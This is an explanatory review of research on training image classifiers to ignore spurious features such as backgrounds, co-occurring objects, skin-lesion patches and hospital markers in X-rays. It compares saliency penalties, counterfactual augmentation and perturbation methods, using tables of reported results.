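Chang and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a linear relationship with overlap, across all the networks they trained. It was 0.4 on ImageNet-9 with next-class backgrounds, 0.08 on flipped Waterbirds and 0.16 on wildlife photographs from new locations. Comparing two Waterbirds networks' saliency maps would therefore give almost no indication of which is more accurate on flipped backgrounds. Earlier work on medical scans had also found a weak link between controlling saliency maps and generalising better.

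### Wildlife cameras, where the backgrounds really change

The third test, which involves no pasting, uses photographs of 15 classes of animals from cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues used the same collection to show how badly classifiers transfer to new places. Chang and colleagues trained on 13,553 images and tested on 15,827 from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones. Because some animals are much rarer than others, they reported AUC, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

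| Added to standard training | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1 | 70.2 |
| Saliency penalty | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| Object replaced, tiled infilling | 86.2 | 70.4 |
| Background replaced, shuffled pixels | 84.2 | 70.8 |
| Background replaced, adversarial changes | 84.9 | 71.9 |
| Tiled counterfactual images and penalty | 86.9 | 74.0 |
| Shuffled factual images and penalty | 88.5 | 73.2 |

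The gains at new locations are small, and standard deviations over three runs were mostly between one and three points. The best combination, at 74.0, is probably a real improvement on 70.2, but the order of the methods in between could easily change with more runs.

Still, the penalty did at least as well here as training on any of the altered images, although it had almost no effect on the pasted images. We would expect this if testing on pasted images favors methods that train on altered images. Most methods also helped more at familiar locations than at new ones, so better overall recognition of animals accounted for much of their benefit. Chang and colleagues suggest that changing light produces misleading backgrounds even when the camera is fixed.

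Swapping in backgrounds from photographs of other animals, the method they had excluded from ImageNet-9, reached only 70.8 at new locations. One possible reason is that wildlife backgrounds contain some useful information. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out that the habitat helps identify the species, although the exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is irrelevant. An elephant is unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest, and when an animal is blurred or half hidden, a classifier may need the habitat to identify it.

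They tested this on a larger collection, with 243 training cameras. They measured macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and then averages over species. At new locations, standard training scored 30.2. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera raised the score to 34.7, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species raised it to 36.5.

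The restricted version keeps a rough link between species and habitat while breaking the link with particular trees and rocks. Masking can't separate the two, because habitat and trees occupy the same pixels. The gain was also smaller with a stronger starting network. With CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, the restricted version raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5.

### Tennis rackets without players

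Sometimes the misleading part of a photograph is another object. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-outlined objects. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person and 41.2% in pictures without one.

The SPIRE method first looks for such dependencies by hiding one object and checking whether the prediction for another changes. In photographs with both a person and a racket, hiding the person changed the racket prediction 63% of the time. This is a more direct explanation than a saliency map. In one example, the map suggested that the network was ignoring the player, but the network no longer detected the racket once the player was removed.

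Looking for high correlations in the data could not have reliably replaced this check. The network relied on people to detect toothbrushes, even though people appear in 54% of toothbrush photographs and 54% of all photographs. In controlled tests with 13 pairs of objects, the network largely ignored the second object in five pairs, even when the two objects were very strongly correlated.

SPIRE then adds edited photographs until the second object no longer predicts the first. Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, where half of all the photographs and 90% of those with people contain a racket. The table compares SPIRE with an earlier method by Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, which removes either the racket or the person at random wherever it can.

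| Photographs with | Before | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After random removal, 62% of the photographs with people contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so the presence of a person still predicts a racket. After SPIRE, both figures are 50%.

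To get there, SPIRE makes each of four edits with probability (2p − 1)/(2p), where p is the share of photographs of people that also contain a racket. With p = 0.9, this is 0.44, or 40 out of 90 photographs. It removes the person from 40 photographs that have both, and the racket from 40. It also adds a person to 40 photographs that have neither, and a racket to 40.

These numbers also solve the problem of visible traces. SPIRE hides objects with grey boxes, and 40 of the boxes appear in photographs with a racket and 40 in photographs without one, so a grey box does not help predict the label. If SPIRE hid people only in photographs with rackets, and made no other edits, a grey box would always indicate a racket.

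This may be why the quality of the infilling mattered little. In a tuning test on one pair of objects, grey boxes gave 70.4% accuracy and generated infilling gave 70.2%. By contrast, Chang and colleagues, whose counterfactual images always carry the "not this class" label, found large differences between types of infilling.

The balancing fails when two objects rarely appear together. SPIRE then has to create photographs with both by adding objects and photographs with neither by removing them, so every grey box is in a photograph without the target object. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, although SPIRE still beat the earlier methods on such pairs.

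On the full COCO dataset, they checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object behind a grey box changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. The box itself can't account for this, since it changed only 7.7% of predictions for the median pair. They retrained only the network's final layer and measured average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks photographs with an object above those without it.

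| Test | Before | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary test photographs | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, reweighted so that the second object is uninformative | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel, photographs of objects in unusual settings | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense, another collection of unusual scenes | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Runways and streets, reweighted for airplanes | 48.9 | 83.2 |

On COCO, the difference in accuracy between photographs with and without the second object shrank by only 14.2% when the target was present and 28.1% when it was absent, so most of the dependence remained. The UnRel result is more encouraging because the photographs are unedited and Plumb and colleagues did no further training for them.

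The large gain came from a separate task, telling runways from streets, in which the network relied heavily on airplanes. Editing a few objects cannot turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE removed airplanes from every photograph that had them and added airplanes to the rest. Average precision on ordinary photographs fell from 95.0 to 92.8.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether SPIRE's advantage came from the balancing. They gave two rival methods the same grey boxes, so the methods differed only in which photographs they edited. SPIRE had the highest accuracy on balanced data. When the target object was absent, the rivals narrowed the accuracy gap between photographs with and without the second object somewhat more than SPIRE did, but they usually lost too much accuracy on balanced data for this to be worthwhile. For the controlled COCO pairs, choosing the right number of each edit therefore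 mattered more than the edit alone.

Simple rebalancing repeats rare combinations instead of editing photographs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found that rebalancing worked better on medical images when combined with training that separates the features used for the disease from those that reveal a confounder such as the patient's sex.

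### Fewer masks, more backgrounds

Drawing a mask for every training photograph takes a lot of work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) instead trains a small network to find the object. On Waterbirds, this network needed only 287 labelled images, about 5% of the training data. The method then cuts out every bird, fills the hole in each background, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout training.

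They also retested Chang and colleagues' method with correct masks for every image, and made the task harder by removing the 240 training images in which the background did not match the bird.

| Training method | Worst group, exceptions kept | Worst group, exceptions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |

If no training image breaks the link between bird and background, the data contain no evidence that the bird matters more. The masks supply this information, so the altered images still worked. Methods that give more weight to rare groups had no rare examples to use and did worse than standard training. Roder and Schweighofer's method reached 92.2%, and its score fell only slightly when they replaced the generated infilling with scrambled pixels. As with SPIRE's grey boxes, this is probably because the filled holes appear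 with both labels.

The 92.2% figure has the same advantage as the ImageNet-9 results, since Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large that advantage is. Exact background swaps, which are possible only because the dataset is made of separable parts, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 94.0%. Edits by an image generator, which a user with ordinary photographs would need, reached 80.0%. The generator rarely damaged the bird but often failed to change the background enough.

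Other recent work on co-occurring objects also uses generated images. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) describes adding generated COCO-style scenes in which the object that usually appears with another has been replaced or removed. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes erasing objects from COCO photographs after enlarging each mask, so that no leftover pixels around the edge show where the object was.

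Altering one spurious feature in training can also make a network more vulnerable to another. Alavi added a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. Suppose the bird contributes 3 points towards the right answer, the background contributes 2, and a misleading watermark takes away 4. The total is 1, so the network is right. If training removes its reliance on the background, the total becomes −1 and the network is wrong.

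The effect in the experiment was smaller. Swapping only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where the watermark was misleading and the background was helpful. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when the training edits covered both features.

Partial coverage also makes bad edits more harmful. Alavi deliberately swapped the bird for one of the other class in 5% of the edited training images and kept the old label. When the edits covered only the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The faulty images made the bird a less reliable cue for the label, and the network could still use the watermark instead.

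## Diseased leaves and skin lesions: perturbing what an expert marks as irrelevant

The methods for animal photographs start from a known spurious feature, the background. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) discovered theirs only by looking at explanations.

They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves they had infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Each sample was a disc of leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. They recorded the discs on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which measures brightness at many wavelengths (380 to 1,010 nanometres here). They also made ordinary colour images from three of those wavelengths. This gave 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy.

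The hyperspectral network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes), even though only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. This looked too good, so Schramowski and colleagues checked the network with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that computes importance at a network's last convolutional layer and projects it back onto the image. For infected leaves, the network was using the agar, even when the spots were clearly visible. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so it was a real sign of infection, but one that doesn't exist outside the laboratory.

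### Correcting the explanation in a loop

Their remedy builds on *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), in which the classifier picks an example and shows a user its prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts. The classifier then retrains on this feedback, and the cycle repeats until the classifier is good enough or the user runs out of time.

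Their CAIPI procedure turns the user's marks into training data. For each marked part, it makes c copies of the example with the same label and a different value in that part. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative, or taken from another example of the same class. The last option would not help against a patch whose shade depends on the class, since the replacement would have the same shade. Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples, but they are factual inputs because the label stays the same.

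A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose the score is w₁ × shape + w₂ × patch, and two copies have the same shape but patch values of 0 and 1. If both lie exactly on the classifier's margin, their scores must be equal, so w₁ × shape = w₁ × shape + w₂, and w₂ must be 0. The procedure works with any kind of classifier because it needs no gradients.

Teso and Kersting tested it on small pictures of clothing with the same corner patches as Decoy MNIST, which encode the class. A simulated user marked the patch correctly in every training image. Test accuracy was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one corrected copy per image and 85.8% with five. The 2017 gradient penalty reached 85.3% without enlarging the training set, whereas adding five copies per image makes the set six times as large.

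For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues used a gradient penalty instead of copies, and applied it at the last convolutional layer. They also simulated the interaction. After a plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason, they masked it in every image. The experiment tests a penalty with complete masks, so it provides little evidence about how many rounds of correction a real user would need.

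| Test images | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average value of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, unaltered | 89% | 87% |

The benefit is 6 points with one replacement and 32 with the other. In the third row, the standard network did no better than guessing (50%). This may be partly because the background value was unlike any agar it had seen, so the second row is probably the fairer test.

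On the ordinary colour images, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 1,000 completely stopped the network from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mostly used wavelengths outside the visible range. Colour images lack these wavelengths, so the colour network had less alternative information to use when the penalty discouraged it from using the agar.

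They also ran a study with 106 people, who watched a simulated classifier improve from 50% to 100% accuracy on tiny black-and-white images. Participants' trust that the classifier had learned the right rule rose significantly when they saw correct explanations or none. Trust did not rise significantly when the explanations pointed to a wrong rule, even though the predictions were the same.

### Coloured patches on benign lesions

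The second dataset, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), has 19,372 images of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images show a colourful patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant images do. A network can therefore classify about half of the benign images correctly from the patch alone.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised reliance on the patches with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition splits each output score into a sum, β + γ, where β is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and γ is the rest. Suppose the "benign" score is 3 × patch + 2 × smoothness, and an image has a patch value of 1 and a smoothness of 0.5. For the patch, β is 3 and γ is 1. In a deep network, the algorithm passes both parts forward layer by layer.

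The training loss adds a penalty for any difference between β and a target value:

λ Σᵢ |β(xᵢ, S) − target|

Here S is the marked group of pixels, and the target for a skin patch is zero. Unlike an input gradient, β measures the combined contribution of a group of pixels, and training doesn't have to differentiate twice. Rieger and colleagues could therefore use VGG16, a large network pretrained on ImageNet, and retrain only its last layers with little extra memory.

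A program made the masks by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and marking those whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. This rule would presumably also mark healthy skin in many non-Caucasian patients.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, same images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Standard, after deleting training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
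| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP gave the best results, but deleting every training image with a patch achieved more than half of the F1 gain without any new method. The comparison with the gradient penalty is also uneven, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train the gradient-penalty model with small batches and little tuning.

CDEP's more distinctive result is on colour, a spurious feature with no particular location in the image. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. With standard training, the network relied on colour and got 0.2% right. A single pixel reveals colour but not shape, so they used CDEP to penalise the contributions of individual pixels in isolation, while still letting the network use groups of pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for the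 gradient penalty. This is above the 10% expected from guessing, but far from solving the task.

### Training on the worst change inside the mask

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, dropped the saliency map from training altogether. If a region is irrelevant, they reasoned, the classifier should still be right whatever the region contains. Their loss is

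Σₙ [ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) ]

where the mask m is 1 on irrelevant pixels and the maximum runs over all changes ε of at most κ per pixel. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss after the most damaging change to the marked pixels, and α sets its weight. Chang and colleagues had to choose an infilling for their factual images, whereas here training looks for the worst one.

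Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a real network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked pixels and averages the loss over several draws.

The adversarial version searches for a damaging change in seven small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping every pixel within κ of its original value. It may not find the change that increases the loss most.

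The interval version replaces each marked pixel with the range of values it could take and computes the resulting range of each output score. Suppose the "benign" score is 3 × patch and the "malignant" score is 2 × irregularity. A malignant lesion with an irregularity of 1 and no patch has scores of 0 and 2, so the classifier is right. If the patch value can vary by up to 1 in either direction, the "benign" score ranges from −3 to 3. Training uses the least favourable combination, 3 for "benign" against 2 for "malignant", which gives a high loss that can be reduced by shrinking the weight on the patch.

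With many layers, the ranges widen and include combinations of scores that no image could produce. Heo and colleagues recommend the interval version only for small networks.

### Why a zero gradient at the training images is not enough

Skin patches are either there or not, and a gradient penalty can miss that kind of feature entirely. Let b be 0 when there is no patch and 1 when there is one, and suppose the patch adds

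4(3b² − 2b³)

to the "benign" score. Adding a patch raises the score by 4. The derivative is 24b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and at b = 1. If every training image has one of these two values, the penalty is zero and the classifier still relies on the patch.

Perturbing b reveals the problem if the perturbation is large enough. With κ = 1, the search can turn "no patch" into "patch" and change the score by 4, but with κ = 0.1 it can raise the score of an unpatched image by only about 0.11.

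Heo and colleagues showed a similar failure by training a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position was supposed to matter. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical near each training point but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary, while interval training produced a nearly vertical one without weight decay.

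They make this argument in two theorems for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They consider a function f of two features, the second of which is irrelevant. Each feature has a length scale θ that controls how quickly f can change along that feature. They give 1/θ² a Gamma distribution with the same mean, q, for both features. A small q favours smooth functions.

Theorem 1 applies when the derivative of f with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. Moving that feature by δ then changes f by at least 2δq times an expression that depends on the two features. Making this lower bound small everywhere requires a small q, which also smooths f along the core feature.

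Theorem 2 concerns training on perturbed inputs. Here the change in f is at most

2 · C · q · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ

C is the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, between any possible input and the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss. δₘₐₓ is the largest such distance to a training example, and fₘₐₓ is the largest value of f. Smoothness helps lower this bound too, but so does reducing C. With q, δₘₐₓ and fₘₐₓ all equal to 1, reducing C from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.1.

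Theorem 1 is weaker than it looks. Its proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, and it leaves unspecified constants that could be negative, in which case the lower bound rules nothing out. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why smoothing matters than as a guarantee of failure. A result in the appendix for two-layer networks fits this explanation. After a gradient penalty is applied, the bound on how much the output can still change grows with the squared size of the weights, which weight decay reduces.

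### Random noise cancels out over many pixels

Perturbation has its own weakness when the irrelevant region is large. In Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1, a linear model predicts a number y from D irrelevant features and one core feature. In the training data, every irrelevant feature equals y exactly, while the core feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K, so a larger K means a more reliable core feature.

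The random-noise version of the method then adds independent noise to each irrelevant feature, with variance 1 in the proof. The best linear predictor weights each feature by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance. The precision is 1 for each irrelevant feature and K for the core feature, so the core feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10:

| Irrelevant features (D) | Weight on the core feature | Total weight on irrelevant features |
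|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each irrelevant feature is noisier than the core feature, but the average of 1,000 of them has a noise variance of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the core feature, so the model learns to take that average.

The same calculation suggests two fixes. With 1,000 irrelevant features, raising the variance of the added noise from 1 to 100 would bring the core feature's weight back to 0.50. Adding the same random number to all the irrelevant features would keep the weight at 0.91 for any D, because averaging cannot remove noise that the features share. For a patch of uniform colour, this would mean recolouring the whole patch instead of adding separate noise to each pixel.

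The proposition covers only random noise, but Heo and colleagues expect the other versions to work poorly too, because the worst change is harder to find when there are more pixels. A gradient penalty does not have this problem in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere and the penalty acts directly on the weights. They therefore add the gradient penalty to the perturbation loss.

### Results on digits, leaves and lesions

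Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST. The decoy fills half of the image, every pixel in that half indicates the label, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the decoy half indicates a different digit.

The table gives average accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for the leaves and lesions. The leaf groups are healthy and infected, and the lesion groups are benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and malignant.

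| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST, average | Leaves, worst group | Lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval | 68.1% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
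| Interval and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Random noise did badly on the digits, as Proposition 1 would suggest. Combining methods made a very large difference there, and the gradients suggest why. After training with the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023, about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half. After interval training it was 6.7, but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit half. The penalty weakened the network's response to the whole image, while interval training shifted the response towards the digit without fully suppressing the decoy.

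On the leaves and lesions, the combined methods were at most a few points better than adversarial training alone, and one of them was slightly worse on the leaves. Results on the lesions varied a lot over the three runs, with standard deviations of 4.3 points for adversarial training and 7.4 for the gradient penalty. On the lesions, combining adversarial training with the gradient penalty took seven times as long as standard training, and the interval combination took 3.5 times as long.

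Heo and colleagues had no photographs of leaves from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of each test image with the average pixel value of the training images. They acknowledge that any method that draws attention away from the background can do well on this test. They also added random noise to the background. At the strongest noise level, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with standard training, 34.8% with the gradient penalty and 50.8% with adversarial training and the penalty combined. The noise test still favours the perturbation methods, which train on altered backgrounds.

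CDEP did much worse in Heo and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper. Heo and colleagues trained small networks from scratch so that every method had the same starting point, while Rieger and colleagues had used a pretrained VGG16. Heo and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy instead of AUC and F1. CDEP had reached 97.2% on the original Decoy MNIST, but the patch there covered only a small corner. Its low scores are evidence that it depends on a good starting network, but they don't show that the earlier results were wrong.

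### Do the lesion classifiers recognise cancer better?

Worst-group accuracy on the lesions rose from 55.9% to 67.5%, but accuracy on cancers fell.

| Training | Benign with patch | Benign without patch | Malignant | Mean of the last two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
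| Adversarial | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The last column is calculated from Heo and colleagues' figures. It covers only images without patches, where the network must judge the lesion itself, and it barely changes between methods. The standard network seems to have treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, so it caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. The other methods mostly shifted the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A doctor could do much the same by raising the score at which the classifier reports cancer, but might not want to, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

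The AUC figures from Rieger and colleagues are consistent with this. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, and CDEP raised it only from 0.87 to 0.89 on images without patches.

Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch by painting over it with its mean value in benign images, which made it look like background skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks given adversarial training, from 98.5% to 81.6% for those given interval training, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for those given interval training with the gradient penalty. Many predictions still depended on the patch, even though the networks had been trained to ignore it. The figures after painting vary by 10 to 17 points between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. There is no matching figure for standard training, so the test also can't show how much reliance fell.

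### Limiting the gradient throughout the masked region

The neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues puts the saliency map back into the loss while keeping the idea of perturbation. Its explanation term is

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

with the maximum over all changes ξ smaller than ε. In the example with the patch that adds 4(3b² − 2b³), the gradient is zero at both training values but 6 halfway between them, so this penalty detects the dependence if ε is at least 0.5.

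If the gradient on the marked pixels never exceeds δ* in the region, changing those pixels by up to ε can move the output by at most δ* × ε. Ghitu and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, δ*ε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes, which isn't true in general. The simpler bound doesn't depend on this assumption.

As with the worst-case loss, training can only approximate the maximum. Ghitu and colleagues use random sampling, an adversarial search, or an upper bound computed with intervals. The formulas they give for these approximations measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image, instead of how large it is. Taken literally, these formulas would not penalise a classifier whose score rises at a constant rate with the patch, since its gradient never changes, whereas the main objective would penalise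 it.

They compared the three versions with Heo and colleagues' combination of interval training and gradient penalty. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard | Interval and gradient penalty | Sampling | Search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images with a planted coloured patch | 48.4% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| ISIC lesions | 51.7% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
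| Leaves, background replaced | 52.5% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

No version was best on all three. Sampling did best on the real lesions but was worse than the older combination on the leaves, where its standard deviation was 29 points. On the lesions, sampling also raised the average accuracy across groups. A change of cut-off alone probably wouldn't do that, so the classifier may have become better at judging lesions, but it is hard to be sure without separate figures for cancers.

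The upper-bound version's accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed network layers, and they report no results for it on their two large pretrained networks. The search version worked on one of these, the language model BERT. They added "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in training and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two names at random in the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with standard training, 64.7% with the 2017 penalty and 83.0% with the search version.

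### Missing and inaccurate masks

Heo and colleagues left open what happens when annotations are incomplete. Ghitu and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST by removing masks from a growing share of the training images. The upper-bound version kept its accuracy until no masks were left, while the 2017 penalty and plain interval training got worse quickly.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, though, because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, while the upper-bound version used no weight decay to begin with. When they held weight decay constant, removing masks made almost no difference to the 2017 penalty or any other method that used weight decay. The older methods may therefore have declined largely because weight decay was reduced. On the skin images with planted patches, however, most methods got slightly worse as masks were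 removed, even with constant weight decay.

Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging them did the most harm. Shifting a mask slightly or moving it elsewhere also reduced accuracy, especially on the skin images, where the masks are large. Shrinking the masks had little effect, which is surprising because a shrunken mask leaves part of the patch unpenalised, and the colour of that part still reveals the label. They do not explain this result. They recommend spending annotation time on a smaller number of accurate masks. Their results also suggest that an annotator who is unsure where a patch ends should draw the mask too small rather than too large.

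## Chest X-rays: better accuracy without better saliency maps

Gradient penalties and altered inputs both assume that a classifier generalises badly because it uses the wrong part of the image. If so, training it to use the right part should improve its accuracy on shifted data, and a more accurate classifier should have a better saliency map. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson et al., 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. Four of the five researchers had introduced GradMask, and they began the work expecting the assumption to hold.

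### Two shifts built from real X-rays

The experiments used two datasets built so that a spurious feature went with a disease 90% of the time in training and had the opposite relationship in the validation and test sets.

The hospital-shift experiment used the NIH X-rays and PadChest, a Spanish collection, to train networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, and the healthy patients came mostly from the NIH. A classifier that used only the hospital to make predictions would have an AUC of 0.90 in training and 0.10 in testing. Every image had the same circular mask, which marked the centre as relevant and the edges as irrelevant because earlier networks had often used the patient's shoulder.

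For the view shift, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The training set had 2,696 images, with boxes marking the pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues also made a version of each dataset without the spurious link. They trained every method from 10 random starting points, or seeds.

The overlap score is the area shared by the mask and an equal number of the most salient pixels, divided by the total area the two cover together. If a mask covers a fraction f of the image, a random map scores about f/(2 − f), which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.05 for a tenth. Scores for the large circle are therefore not comparable with scores for the small pneumonia boxes.

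### ActDiff and the masked-training control

Their new method, ActDiff (short for activation difference), doesn't use a saliency map in training. For each image x, it does the following:

1. Keep the pixels inside the mask and shuffle those outside, in a new random order each time. This removes shapes such as shoulders but keeps the overall range of brightness.
2. Pass both the original and the masked image through the network, and record the internal representation h, a list of numbers from a late layer.
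3. Add the distance between the two representations to the usual loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ ‖h(x_masked) − h(x)‖

Suppose h is (2, 5, 1) for the full image and (2, 1, 1) for the masked one. The distance between them is 4, all from the second number, which must depend on something outside the mask. Training can reduce the penalty by removing that dependence. Tao and Shokri's 2025 method uses a similar idea.

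To test whether these more complex methods are necessary, Viviano and colleagues trained a control network with the ordinary loss on the masked images alone, then tested it on full images. They also ran both GradMask and the 2017 gradient penalty, as well as an adversarial version of ActDiff, in which a second network learns to distinguish the two representations and the classifier learns to prevent this.

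### Overlap and accuracy on crosses and X-rays

The first test of the methods used synthetic images with one or two crosses. A box in a bottom corner indicated the correct number of crosses in training and the wrong number in testing. Standard training scored an AUC of 0, while networks trained with ActDiff learned the task. GradMask and the 2017 penalty stopped the network from just following the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across the trained networks, higher overlap went with higher accuracy, as hypothesized. But masked training produced some networks that solved the task even though their saliency maps still highlighted the box.

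The X-ray results were less consistent. The table gives means over the 10 seeds, with overlap measured on input gradients.

| Training | Hospital shift, test AUC | Hospital shift, overlap | View shift, test AUC | View shift, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial version | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
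| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the hospital shift, ActDiff and GradMask raised both accuracy and overlap. Masked training had the highest accuracy but did not improve overlap, and its average saliency map highlighted the shoulder more than the standard network's did.

On the view shift, ActDiff raised AUC from the standard network's 0.20 to 0.68 without improving overlap. GradMask had the best overlap but raised AUC only to 0.49, no better than guessing. The standard network scored so far below chance that it must have been relying heavily on the view. GradMask probably removed much of that reliance without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

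Viviano and colleagues plotted accuracy against overlap for every seed and found no positive relationship on either X-ray dataset, although they had found one with the crosses. Chang and colleagues had also found only weak correlations between accuracy and overlap on animal photographs.

The methods could hurt performance when there was no spurious link to remove. On the balanced hospital data, standard training scored 0.93 and ActDiff 0.63. On the balanced view data, standard training scored 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and masked training 0.50. GradMask performed almost as well as standard training on both datasets. Müller and Berens likewise found that methods for separating disease features from confounders helped when the spurious correlation in training was strong.

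### Did the penalties cause the gains?

The study's appendix casts doubt on whether the penalty caused ActDiff's large gain. Viviano and colleagues repeated their search for the best settings, this time allowing much smaller values of λ. On the view shift, the selected λ was about 10⁻¹², which makes the penalty negligible, yet AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Something else must therefore have produced most of the gain. One candidate is the learning rate, the size of each training step, which was almost 600 times smaller than in standard training.

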